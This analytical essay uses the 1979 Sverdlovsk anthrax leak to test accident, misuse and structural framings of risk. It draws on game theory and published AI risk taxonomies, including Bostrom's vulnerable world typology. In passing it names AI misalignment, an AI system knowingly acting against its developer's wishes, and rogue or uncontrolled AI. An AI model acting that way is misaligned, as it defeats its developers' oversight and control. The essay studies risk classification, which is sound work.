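The superpowers had dropped inspections from the Biological Weapons Convention, and a simple two-player example helps show how their absence could interact with fear and ambition. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured what these outcomes were worth to either government.

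Suppose two governments have signed a ban and each secretly decides whether to comply or cheat. If both comply, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Let *p* be the chance that the other side cheats. A government that complies can expect 3 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p*, or 3 − 3*p*. One that cheats can expect 2 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*, or 2 − *p*. Complying is therefore better only if *p* is below one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both governments do best when both comply, but a government that thinks the other will probably cheat does better by cheating too.

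Now suppose the payoff for cheating alone is 4 instead of 2, perhaps because a secret monopoly on a weapon is very valuable. The expected payoff for cheating becomes 4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, which is exactly one point more than for complying, whatever *p* is. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a government cheats even if it is certain the other side is honest.

| Chance that the other side cheats | Comply | Cheat, if cheating alone pays 2 | Cheat, if cheating alone pays 4 |
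|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 50 percent | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 70 percent | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

If cheating alone is worth 2.5, a government should comply only when it thinks the chance that the other side will cheat is below one third. If cheating alone is worth more than 3, the government should cheat even if it is certain the other side will comply.

In both versions, the lack of verification leaves each government guessing about *p* and raises the value of cheating alone, because the cheater can expect to keep its secret. Still, inspections might not have settled Soviet doubts. Wellerstein accepts that inspectors can't verify research that has both peaceful and military uses, but argues that tons of anthrax are hard to hide. Inspectors could therefore have found a Soviet production plant much more easily than they could have disproved the story that American universities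 were doing secret research.

The example treats each government as one person, but the Soviet government was many people, whose interests could differ from the country's. Suppose the country has the stag hunt's payoffs, but the decision-makers gain an extra 1.5 points from having a program, in budgets, laboratories and promotions. Cheating then gives them 3.5 − *p*, which is always more than the 3 − 3*p* they get from complying. They will cheat however likely the rival is to comply, even though the country would be better off if both sides complied. From the outside, this looks the same as a prisoner's dilemma.

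### Fear or temptation?

Records from 1969 to 1971 could distinguish between these possibilities. If the leaders cheated out of fear, their papers should contain estimates of secret American work and some effort to check them, and the program should have shrunk as evidence of American honesty accumulated. If they cheated to gain an advantage, their papers should describe the benefits of having weapons that the Americans lacked, and reassurance should have made no difference. If the program resulted from lobbying, the records should contain promises about institutes and funding, with the American threat as a supporting argument.

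Those records are still closed. The released Soviet papers, introduced in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), date from the last years of the Cold War. Leitenberg, who also used such papers, found that officials were discussing the program as early as November 1986. They proposed to destroy the stockpiles and keep everything else, but the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989.

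Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats raised the program with Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although the papers show that he knew. By then Soviet intelligence had gone almost two decades without finding an American program, and relations with Washington were better than they had been since the Second World War. If fear of an American program had been the main reason for the Soviet one, the Soviet program should have been winding down. Military officials were lying to the Politburo about it, and in January 1992 they advised Yeltsin to continue it. Their behavior fits an institution protecting itself better than it fits a government worried about American germs. It is weaker evidence of Brezhnev's motives twenty years earlier.

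Some evidence from the earlier period suggests that Soviet leaders were tempted to seek an advantage. According to the New York Review of Books essay, the Soviet authorities saw the convention as a chance to acquire a monopoly on biological weapons. Zilinskas cites a report that Brezhnev told the Politburo in 1971 that communists would "have to string along with the capitalists for a while" before returning to a more aggressive policy. The secrecy is also a clue, because a weapon that the enemy doesn't know about cannot deter an attack. A government that conceals one must want it for surprise or for use, or must be hiding it because it is illegal. The Soviet part in removing verification from the treaty also looks suspicious, but it proves little, because the Americans wanted verification removed too and had ended their own weapons program.

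It is also unclear how useful a monopoly would have been. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a Soviet plan in which waves of plague would kill Americans who had survived a nuclear attack. Yet Leitenberg, a co-author of the book, says Soviet delivery systems could reach Europe, China and Alaska but not the rest of the United States. The military may have expected to solve this problem later, or it may have been developing weapons without a clear idea of how to use them. Wellerstein reports that Leitenberg was not sure what the program was for.

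### How far "arms race" fits

The Soviet Union was competing with the United States in missiles and other military technology, and this made its generals receptive to any warning about a new American weapon. In biological weapons, the two countries were in something like a race between 1945 and 1969, although each could see only part of what the other was doing. The term "arms race" is misleading after 1969, because the Soviet program expanded when the American one closed and continued for another two decades.

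Domestic interests probably explain the expansion best. A scientist who wanted money and a general who wanted to save his program found an argument that the rest of the system could not easily check, and some of those who heard it doubtless believed it. The treaty was unverifiable, so the Soviet Union could sign it and cheat at little risk. That made the plan feasible but gave nobody a reason to want the weapons. The American deception mattered least, since the program would probably have expanded without it. A single set of General Staff minutes could change this ranking, particularly if it showed that the generals had wanted a monopoly before Ovchinnikov approached them.

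Compound 19 predates the expansion. The army built it when the Americans were working on the same weapons, and it was still running in 1979 because the program's defenders had won their argument at the start of the decade. They won more because of the threat they described than because of anything the United States was then doing with anthrax.

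## Was it an accident, misuse or a structural failure?

The leak looks like an accident if one starts with the fault inside Compound 19, and like misuse if one starts with the broken treaty. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote their 2019 essay because they thought people studying the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) were choosing between these two labels after looking only at the end of the causal chain.

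### The last step and the slope

The accident perspective focuses on the system that behaved in an unintended way, and the misuse perspective on the person who used it badly. Under both perspectives, governments act on this last step in the causal chain by writing ethical guidelines for engineers, restricting obviously dangerous technology and punishing culprits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the chain is often much longer, and that policymakers who follow it further back find more places to intervene.

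Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example was a March 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision software. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the woman early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same internal and market pressures.

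The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, published after the essay appeared, had a different emphasis. It named the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. So even people who agree to look only at the last step can disagree about whether to blame the software, the disabled brake or the phone.

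Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that many people might set off an avalanche, so a policy that relies on stopping them has to stop every one.

One way to test these explanations is to ask how far the risk would fall if one agent behaved differently. If harm would become much less likely once a malicious person lost the motive or the means, the main problem is misuse. If greater care by an engineer would have that effect, the main problem is accident. If the risk would stay basically the same, the cause lies in the incentives and surroundings that the agents share.

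Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a complement to the accident and misuse perspectives, so *Clarifications* can treat the Uber crash as a case of some incompetence combined with bad incentives. It also warns against asking what proportion of all AI risk is structural, because analysts can view any risk structurally. They can sensibly ask instead how much the incentives contributed to a particular risk, or how much changing them would reduce it.

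### Changing one actor at a time

The test can apply either to the Sverdlovsk leak of 2 April 1979 or to the chance of some leak from Compound 19 over the years it operated. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were concerned with the level of risk, and a change that would have prevented the leak that day might have done little to lower the risk over those years.

If Alibek's story is true, a technician who replaced the filter or a supervisor who read the note would have saved at least 66 lives, but would have done much less to reduce the long-term risk. The next shift would have run the same equipment under the same commanders, and a plant where one overlooked note can release anthrax probably has other weak points. A better-run institute, with checks that did not depend on anyone's memory, would have prevented the leak and reduced that risk. If the air-handling system was defective, as Leitenberg and Zilinskas's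 sources said, the leak may not have been caused by a careless technician at all.

The Soviet leadership could have removed almost all the danger by obeying the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and closing the plant by December 1975. The only remaining risk in 1979 would have come from whatever vaccine work the army kept. Because a single decision by one government would have been enough, the danger is harder to call structural. Nixon had made such a decision during the same rivalry, which is the best evidence that the Cold War did not force governments to keep plants like Compound 19.

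But a government is a much larger agent than the malicious individual and the engineer in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples, and the result of the test changes with the size of the agent. If we replace only Brezhnev, the General Staff still decides what counts as a threat, General Smirnov still wants to save his program, and Ovchinnikov still wants money for biology. Something similar happened in 1985, when Gorbachev came to power. He knew about the program and wanted better relations with the West, yet it outlasted him. The comparison is imperfect because Gorbachev also chose to lie about the program. Still, Compound 19 looks like misuse if we treat the Soviet state as one actor, but much more like a structural problem if we treat the state as thousands of officials with careers to protect. In that case, the problem was mostly inside the Soviet system, since the Americans had already stopped.

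The treaty is different because no government could have strengthened it alone. If Britain had pushed harder for inspections, it would still have faced two superpowers that preferred a treaty without them. By the one-actor test, the lack of inspections is the most clearly structural part of the story, but it is hard to know what inspections would have achieved. Moscow might have refused to sign, or it might have signed and kept inspectors away from its military sites, as Russia did in the 1990s. At best, the prospect of inspections would have made the Soviet program's expansion in the early 1970s harder to justify.

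### Would fixing one plant have been enough?

The Soviet authorities closed the Sverdlovsk plant after the leak, but this probably did not solve the problem. Fatal accidents elsewhere in the program, one before the leak and one after it, suggest that the problem was not limited to one badly run building.

The earlier one is the smallpox outbreak on the Aral Sea that Zilinskas described. On 30 July 1971 the military tested a smallpox weapon on Vozrozhdeniya Island. The research ship *Lev Berg* came within about 15 km of the island, although ships were supposed to stay 40 km away. A technician who took plankton samples on deck fell ill a week later and went home to the port of Aralsk, where her doctor gave her antibiotics and aspirin. She recovered, but her nine-year-old brother and then eight other people caught the disease. A young woman and two babies died, all of them unvaccinated. Health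 workers vaccinated about 50,000 people in less than two weeks.

The main witness for the link to the weapons test is General Pyotr Burgasov, who told Meselson in 1986 that contaminated meat had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He was candid about the Aral outbreak only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and he wrongly recalled that everyone the technician infected had died. Some specialists think the technician caught smallpox on shore at one of the ship's stops, in which case the outbreak would not have been a weapons accident.

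The later accident took place at Vector, a Biopreparat institute in Koltsovo, Siberia. In April 1988 a scientist there, Nikolai Ustinov, pricked himself with a syringe while injecting a guinea pig with Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, and died about two weeks later. According to Alibek's memoir, the program kept the virus from Ustinov's body for weapons work.

The immediate failures were different at each site. At the Aral Sea a ship sailed too close to a test, at Sverdlovsk a building released unfiltered air, and at Koltsovo a needle slipped. Two of the sites belonged to the army and one to Biopreparat, so repairs at Compound 19 would not have made the other two safer. All three sites were part of an offensive program that handled large numbers of dangerous agents in secret.

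But laboratories with lawful purposes have similar accidents. In 2004 another scientist at Vector, Antonina Presnyakova, died after pricking herself with a needle that carried Ebola virus, during what the institute described as vaccine research. In 1978, seven months before the Sverdlovsk leak, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox. She worked in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory, and nobody has settled how the virus reached her.

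The closest parallel to Sverdlovsk happened in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. A factory that made an animal vaccine against brucellosis, a rarely fatal bacterial disease, used expired disinfectant, and its exhaust carried live bacteria over the neighborhood. More than 10,000 people tested positive for infection. The factory had no weapons to hide and was not built because of an arms race.

These cases make it hard to argue that only a weapons program could have caused a leak like the one in Sverdlovsk. They do not show whether weapons sites were more dangerous than lawful ones, because comparing accident rates would require knowing how many people handled which agents for how long, and how many accidents the Soviet military kept secret.

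### Why the shares add up to more than 100 percent

An example with invented numbers can show how carelessness and the weapons program worked together. If a plant like Compound 19 had a 2 percent chance of a deadly leak each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one leak in 20 years would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent.

If better maintenance and supervision cut the yearly chance to 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one leak in 20 years would fall to 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 percent. If the government never ran the plant, the chance would be zero. If inspections under the treaty would have had an even chance of closing the plant at the start, they would have halved the original risk.

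| Change | Chance of a leak in 20 years | Share of the original risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 percent | 0 percent |
| Better care at the plant | 9.5 percent | 71 percent |
| Inspections with an even chance of closing the plant | 16.6 percent | 50 percent |
| No weapons program | 0 percent | 100 percent |

Better care would remove 71 percent of the risk and ending the program all of it, which adds up to 171 percent, or 221 percent with inspections. The total exceeds 100 percent because the same risk is counted more than once. Better care takes away 23.7 of the 33.2 percentage points, and ending the program takes away those same 23.7 points and the other 9.5. Carelessness could kill people only because there was a plant, and the plant was so dangerous partly because of the carelessness. Asking for the one true cause of the leak makes as little sense as asking how much of a rectangle's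 area is due to its length.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives shares that add up to 100 percent. It averages each cause's contribution over the orders in which the causes could be introduced. If the plant comes first, it accounts for 9.5 points and the carelessness for 23.7. If the carelessness comes first, it accounts for nothing, because it cannot cause a leak without a plant, and the plant accounts for all 33.2 points. On average, the program gets 64 percent of the blame and carelessness 36 percent.

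The result is less exact than it looks because it depends on how well we think the plant could have been run. If good care means a yearly risk of 0.1 percent instead of 0.5 percent, the program's share falls to 53 percent, although nothing about the actual plant or its staff has changed.

The same method shows why repairing one site may achieve little. With ten such plants, each with a 2 percent yearly risk, the chance of at least one leak in 20 years is 98 percent. Closing one plant after a leak would lower that chance only to 97 percent for the next 20 years, while raising all ten to the better standard would lower it to 63 percent. The real Soviet sites differed in what they handled and how well they ran, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect.

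The counterfactual test identifies changes that would have prevented the harm, but it does not show which of the conditions was wrong. Closing the vaccine factory in Lanzhou, for example, would have removed all risk of a leak from it, yet nobody would call the factory a case of misuse for that reason. To call Compound 19 misuse, we must also judge that its purpose was illegitimate, and the BWC provides the basis for that judgment.

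### Where published taxonomies would put the leak

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the sources of AI risk into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. It places the Sverdlovsk leak under organizational risks, with the Challenger, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island disasters, to show that catastrophes happen even without strong competition. According to the paper, investigations found that a procedural failure and poor maintenance caused the release, at a state facility that faced no significant competitive pressure.

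Hendrycks and colleagues are partly right, since no American plant was competing with Compound 19 in 1979. But the program's defenders had kept it going by warning of secret American work, so competition still played some part in the plant's survival. Hendrycks and colleagues are also more certain about the cause than the evidence allows, since Meselson's team admitted that it did not know what had caused the release.

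*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* lists the Soviet Union among the countries that developed biological weapons in its chapter on malicious use, but discusses the Sverdlovsk leak under organizational risks. The paper also describes how such risks can combine, with a hypothetical case in which a race leads a company to spend less on security, its AI system leaks, and a criminal uses it. At Sverdlovsk, by contrast, the deliberate wrong came before the accident, since the Soviet Union was already developing biological weapons when the anthrax leaked.

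*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of AI risks to whole societies, sorts risks by accountability. Its decision tree branches on whether one group is mainly accountable for the technology, whether the creators expect a major effect on society and a substantial risk, whether they intend harm, and whether they work for a state. All of these are true of a weapons plant, which puts it on the last branch, "state weaponization". But Critch and Russell also mention "a lab leak" as an example on a much earlier branch, for technology whose impact is bigger than its creators expected.

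One of Critch and Russell's fictional stories shows how both answers could be right. A social media company generates hateful text to train a filter against hate speech, and the text leaks. The company is like a laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine. If Compound 19's officials had been telling the truth about their vaccine work, the leak would belong on the "bigger than expected" branch. Since the plant was very likely making weapons, the leak belongs under state weaponization. If a Soviet general sincerely wanted only to deter an attack and intended no harm, the tree would instead lead to "willful indifference", where harm is a side effect of some other goal. Critch and Russell's questions are about purpose and expectation, so a leak from a weapons plant and a deliberate attack with the same weapon can end on the same branch.

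A scheme with several dimensions handles the case better. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. It codes each one by who caused it, whether it was intentional and whether it came before or after deployment, with exactly one answer to each question. It codes the kind of harm separately. The Sverdlovsk leak would be human, unintentional and before deployment, because the army never used the weapon. Its harm would fall under weapons and mass harm, which is part of the category "malicious actors and misuse". The coding can therefore record both accident and misuse without treating them as competing explanations. Even with separate codes, 21 percent of the risks ended up under "Other", because the cause was ambiguous or had been attributed to an interaction between people and AI.

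Google DeepMind's classification of AI risks has a gap that matters for states. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's wishes, has no counterpart in an anthrax plant. Misuse means a user deliberately causing harm against the developer's intent. The Soviet state was both the developer and the intended user of its anthrax, so it could not misuse it in this sense. Structural risks are harms that a change in one person's behavior or one system's safety controls would not have prevented, but a working filter would have prevented this leak. That leaves mistakes, which Shah and colleagues set aside because they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle them.

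Dafoe co-authored the DeepMind paper, which repeats the caution in his 2019 essay. Shah and colleagues write that their four areas are not exhaustive and that many real cases will mix them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts, has chapters on malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Biological weapons come under malicious use and unreliable systems under malfunctions, so a leak from a weapons plant would fit either chapter. The systemic chapter covers the labor market and human autonomy. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the previous edition, lists that edition's systemic risks as including market concentration, environmental harm and privacy. In both editions "systemic" refers mainly to the effects of widespread use, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea concerns pressure on the people who build and run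 a technology. Two analysts could therefore both call a risk systemic or structural and mean different things.

| Scheme | Where the leak would fall | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Organizational risks | The failure of procedure, with little competition at the time |
| Critch and Russell | State weaponization, or "bigger than expected" for a vaccine laboratory | The purpose of the anthrax |
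| Slattery and colleagues | Human, unintentional, before deployment, in the weapons field | Separate codes for the cause and the kind of harm |
| Shah and colleagues | Mistakes | A working filter would have prevented it |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use or malfunctions | Whether the analyst starts from the weapon or the fault |

Hendrycks and colleagues classified the leak themselves. The other classifications apply AI schemes to a case they weren't written for, and someone else might answer a question differently. Even so, there is a pattern in the disagreement. The leak counts as an accident in schemes that classify by the release and as misuse in schemes that classify by the purpose. None of the schemes puts it mainly under competition.

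### Does a simpler rule settle it?

A skeptic could argue that we should classify a disaster by its proximate cause, the last event before the harm. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their own four categories as proximate causes. This rule puts the Sverdlovsk leak in one category, accident, because unfiltered air escaped and nobody wanted it to. Someone compiling laboratory safety statistics could reasonably adopt the rule because they need exactly one entry per event.

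The rule's answer depends on what we count as the harm, though. If the harm was infection, the last event before it was the leak on 2 April. If the harm was death, which came days or weeks later, the last event was the army's failure to warn the city's doctors. We don't know whether the commanders knew what had escaped. If they did, their silence was deliberate, and the last event before many of the deaths was not an accident. The rule also puts Compound 19 in the same category as the vaccine factory in Lanzhou, which is useful to an engineer who designs exhaust systems but not to a government that wants to know whether a treaty has failed.

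One could also object that taxonomies of this kind are meant to sort sources of risk, not events. A list of what might go wrong can have separate entries for carelessness and for weapons programs even if one disaster involves both. This seems correct, and it agrees with what Zwetsloot and Dafoe, *Clarifications*, and Shah and colleagues say about their own categories. But when people use a famous disaster to illustrate one entry, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, readers may conclude that the other entries had nothing to do with it. And if analysts count each past disaster under only one heading and then set priorities by the totals, they will undercount whichever cause usually comes earlier in the chain of events.

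The hardest objection to answer is that Sverdlovsk crosses these categories only in the trivial sense that every accident has background causes. A car crash needs roads, an oil industry and a driver with somewhere to go, but nobody concludes that car crashes are hard to classify. If the objection is right, the observation that Sverdlovsk crosses categories is uninformative, because it would be true of any accident.

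A background condition should count as part of the explanation for an accident only if it greatly raised the risk, people could realistically have changed it, and it would have been misuse or a structural failure even if nothing had leaked. The oil industry doesn't explain a particular crash because nobody could have removed it to prevent the crash. The Soviet weapons program meets all three tests. Without it there would have been little or no anthrax to leak, Nixon had shown that a superpower could end such a program, and the Soviet program broke a treaty whether or not anyone died. The work in Birmingham and Lanzhou had no comparably wrongful purpose. So Sverdlovsk was both an accident and a product of misuse, unlike most laboratory accidents.

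The structural part of the case is weaker. The American threat the program's defenders cited was out of date, and inspections might not have reached Compound 19. Incentives inside the Soviet system come closer to meeting the standard, because they helped keep the program going under several leaders. But anyone who calls the leak structural should specify that they mean these incentives, since most readers will assume they mean the arms race.

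### Negligence and blame

People also argue about the labels because the labels seem to assign blame. In the post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) criticized how the terms are applied to existential risk, or "x-risk", the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. He argued that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and so absolves people who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests that someone intended the disaster, although almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thought that most existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change, and came from people who accept some danger to others for a large personal benefit. He later clarified that he objected mainly to using the two words as a dichotomy.

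Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, replied that the words had the opposite connotations for him. When a company's product fails, "accident" suggests to him that the company is at fault. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. "Structural" sounds to him as if no person or organization did anything wrong. He agreed that when no product is involved, "accident" can suggest that nobody is to blame. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that the word encourages people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives will keep pushing them to take less care.

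Both worries apply to Sverdlovsk. The Soviet meat story blamed feed-plant workers and farmers, and the missing-filter account also blames someone near the bottom of the hierarchy. Krueger worries that attention stays on such people while those who ordered the work escape it. But a Soviet general could use the word "structural" to argue that the Cold War had left him no choice, and Shah's reading of the word would give him that excuse.

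Other participants tried to separate blame from intention. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, favored using "accident" for every outcome the designers did not want, however reckless they had been. He pointed out that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Rob Bensinger proposed a rule for cases that fit both accident and misuse, such as a would-be dictator who loses control of his own AI. He would count these as accidents, because a person's aims hardly matter once they cannot be achieved.

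Under Bensinger's rule, Sverdlovsk would be an accident. The army's aims made no difference to the danger the spores posed to residents downwind, but they explain why the spores were there. In Bensinger's example, a would-be dictator loses control of an AI, and someone with better aims might have caused the same disaster. Sverdlovsk differs because a Soviet government with better aims would not have had the plant.

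The law offers finer distinctions than either pair of words. A commenter on *Clarifications* listed them, from the most to the least blameworthy:

- intent
- oblique intent, where a person knows that the harm will follow as a side effect
- recklessness, where a person knows that it might
- negligence, where a person should have known that it might
- accident, where nobody could have been expected to know

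These grades apply to people, and the people involved at Sverdlovsk fall under different ones. The leadership intended to have the weapons but not to kill its own citizens, so the most plausible charge against it for the 66 deaths is recklessness. Its officials knew that anthrax was deadly and allowed a plant that handled it to operate in a city of 1.2 million. A commander who knew a filter was missing and kept production running would also have been reckless. A technician who forgot to replace the filter would have been negligent at most, and perhaps not even that if nobody had explained what the building contained.

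According to *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of accountability for AI, responsibility spread across an organization's roles, teams and levels of hierarchy can become so diluted that no single person is answerable. Secrecy made this worse at Compound 19. Without a record from inside the plant, nobody can say with confidence whether the commander was reckless or the technician negligent, or whether either knew on the evening of 2 April that anything had gone wrong.

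## Where does the case fall in Bostrom's typology of dangerous technologies?

The schemes considered so far classify harms by how they came about. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom instead considered which technologies would wreck civilization if people went on behaving as they do now. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thought humanity had avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy.

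His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
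- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The second feature describes the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) well, since its members had no way to check on one another. The first fits the Soviet Union badly, because the state watched its citizens closely. But the KGB used that power to protect the weapons program and confiscate the hospital records. Bostrom doubted that domestic surveillance would help much when the danger comes from states, and thought it might even make things worse.

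Bostrom regarded the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

### The four types

Bostrom distinguished four ways in which a technology could make civilization vulnerable.

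| Type | Who would cause the devastation | Why it would happen | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups from the apocalyptic residual | The technology is so destructive and so easy to use that some of them will use it | Nuclear bombs that anyone could make from common materials |
| 2a | A few powerful actors, usually states | They can devastate civilization and have incentives to use that ability | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
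| 2b | A great many actors, none of them important alone | Each has an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | Normally responsible people adopting a new technology | The technology carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Bostrom's Type 0 requires that the disaster come from bad luck rather than a failure of coordination. Even with proper coordination, the people involved would have gone ahead, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms.

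Bostrom's paper does not mention Sverdlovsk, Biopreparat or the Soviet biological program. Its remarks on biology mostly concern individuals and small groups. In a scenario called "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people working for a year could release an agent that kills billions. Bostrom counted this as Type 1, and noted that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda had both sought biological weapons. He also listed advances in biological weapons among the possible sources of a Type 2a black ball, so his typology allows for state programs, although he did not examine one.

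### How far the leak falls below the threshold

Bostrom defined "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP lasting more than a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of the world's population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by no more than 15 percent, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

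About 4.4 billion people were alive in 1979, so Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of the world population was then roughly 660 million deaths. The leak killed 66 people that we know of, one ten-millionth of that number. Even if anthrax had killed all 1.2 million inhabitants of Sverdlovsk, the toll would have been less than 0.2 percent of the threshold. Anthrax almost never passes from person to person, so no single leak of it could have come close.

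The program as a whole is harder to dismiss because it also worked on contagious diseases. According to a defector's testimony on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, it stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of smallpox and plague. Smallpox killed about three in ten unvaccinated people who caught it, so half of an unvaccinated world would have had to catch it to reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of the population dead. In the 1970s vaccination made that very unlikely, and health workers stopped the Aral Sea outbreak after ten cases. Countries gave up routine vaccination around 1980, so the smallpox stocks became more dangerous during the program's last decade. A large attack might eventually have approached the threshold, but nobody has shown that it would have.

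### Was it easy enough for a small group?

A Type 1 technology can be extremely easy to use and moderately destructive, or moderately easy to use and extremely destructive. The Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people, so it shows what a determined state could do, not what five people could do in a year. But its size is imperfect evidence that biological weapons are hard to make, because the army wanted tons of them and enough factories for a world war, and a terrorist group would need neither.

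A state program can also make Type 1 more likely if its knowledge spreads, which is close to the argument Meselson made to Kissinger in 1969. NTI reports that analysts still worry about the security of Russia's pathogen collections and about who might recruit former Soviet weapons scientists. These worries concern what might happen after a program, though, and the leak itself did not give any outsider a weapon.

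Type 2b does not fit at all, because it covers cases where millions of people each do a little harm, and the danger here came from a few dozen sites under one government.

### Did Soviet leaders have a reason to use the weapons?

Type 2a requires that a state have both terrible weapons and an incentive to use them. Zilinskas writes that the Soviet leadership ordered the Ministry of Defense to develop strategies and tactics for using biological weapons, so the Soviets at least planned for their use. The plans are still secret.

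In February 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, who was in charge of the armed forces, said publicly that the Soviet Union would keep to its agreement not to use poison gas or bacteriological weapons, but that if its enemies used them, it was fully prepared to use them too, on the aggressors' own soil. Zilinskas says the civilian leaders thought this a gross indiscretion because it revealed that the country had such weapons. Voroshilov was describing retaliation rather than an incentive to strike first, and he was speaking four decades before the leak.

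Bostrom's model for Type 2a is a first strike that destroys the enemy's ability to hit back. Biological weapons are poor at this. The most common incubation period in Sverdlovsk was nine or ten days, and a country attacked this way would still have had its missiles and submarines. The Soviet plan to spread plague among the survivors of a nuclear attack would not have created a new incentive to cause devastation, because nuclear weapons would already have begun it.

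The best counterargument is that a biological attack can look like a natural epidemic. Outsiders argued for thirteen years about whether the Sverdlovsk deaths came from bad meat, even though they had Soviet doctors, émigrés and satellite images to consult. A government that expected to escape blame might attack without fearing retaliation. This is a plausible incentive for a small, secret attack, but a much weaker one for an attack that kills hundreds of millions, since a disease contagious enough to do that could also spread back to Soviet cities.

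The world survived the expanded program, which ran for about twenty years until 1992, but it could have done so even if the risk was serious. If the chance of devastation had been 10 percent a year, the chance of getting through twenty years would have been 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would have been 82 percent. Survival is therefore evidence against a yearly risk of 10 percent, but hardly against 1 percent. Bostrom's definition has no deadline, and a steady risk of 1 percent a year adds up to a 95 percent chance of devastation over 300 years. The case for Type 2a is weak because the incentive to use the weapons was weak, not because the world survived.

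### A danger its makers knew about

Type 0 requires a hidden risk, but the Soviet authorities had known for decades that a biological institute could endanger a city. In 1937 Abram Berlin, deputy director of the army's biological institute outside Moscow, unknowingly infected himself with plague while testing a vaccine. He traveled to Moscow to report on the work and infected two other people. All three died. According to Zilinskas, Kremlin officials concluded that the institute had put the city's population at risk and moved the institute to a lake island about 350 km away. The army still put an anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk after the war.

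The case does not fit Bostrom's category of hidden risk, which covers risks that the people deciding whether to use a technology have failed to see. Residents were unaware of the risk only because the army kept it secret, even from local health authorities during the outbreak, as Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* notes. The staff may not have realized on the day that spores had got out, but they would still have known what anthrax can do.

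### The best case for a place in the scheme

One of Bostrom's examples comes close to an accident inside a state weapons program. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

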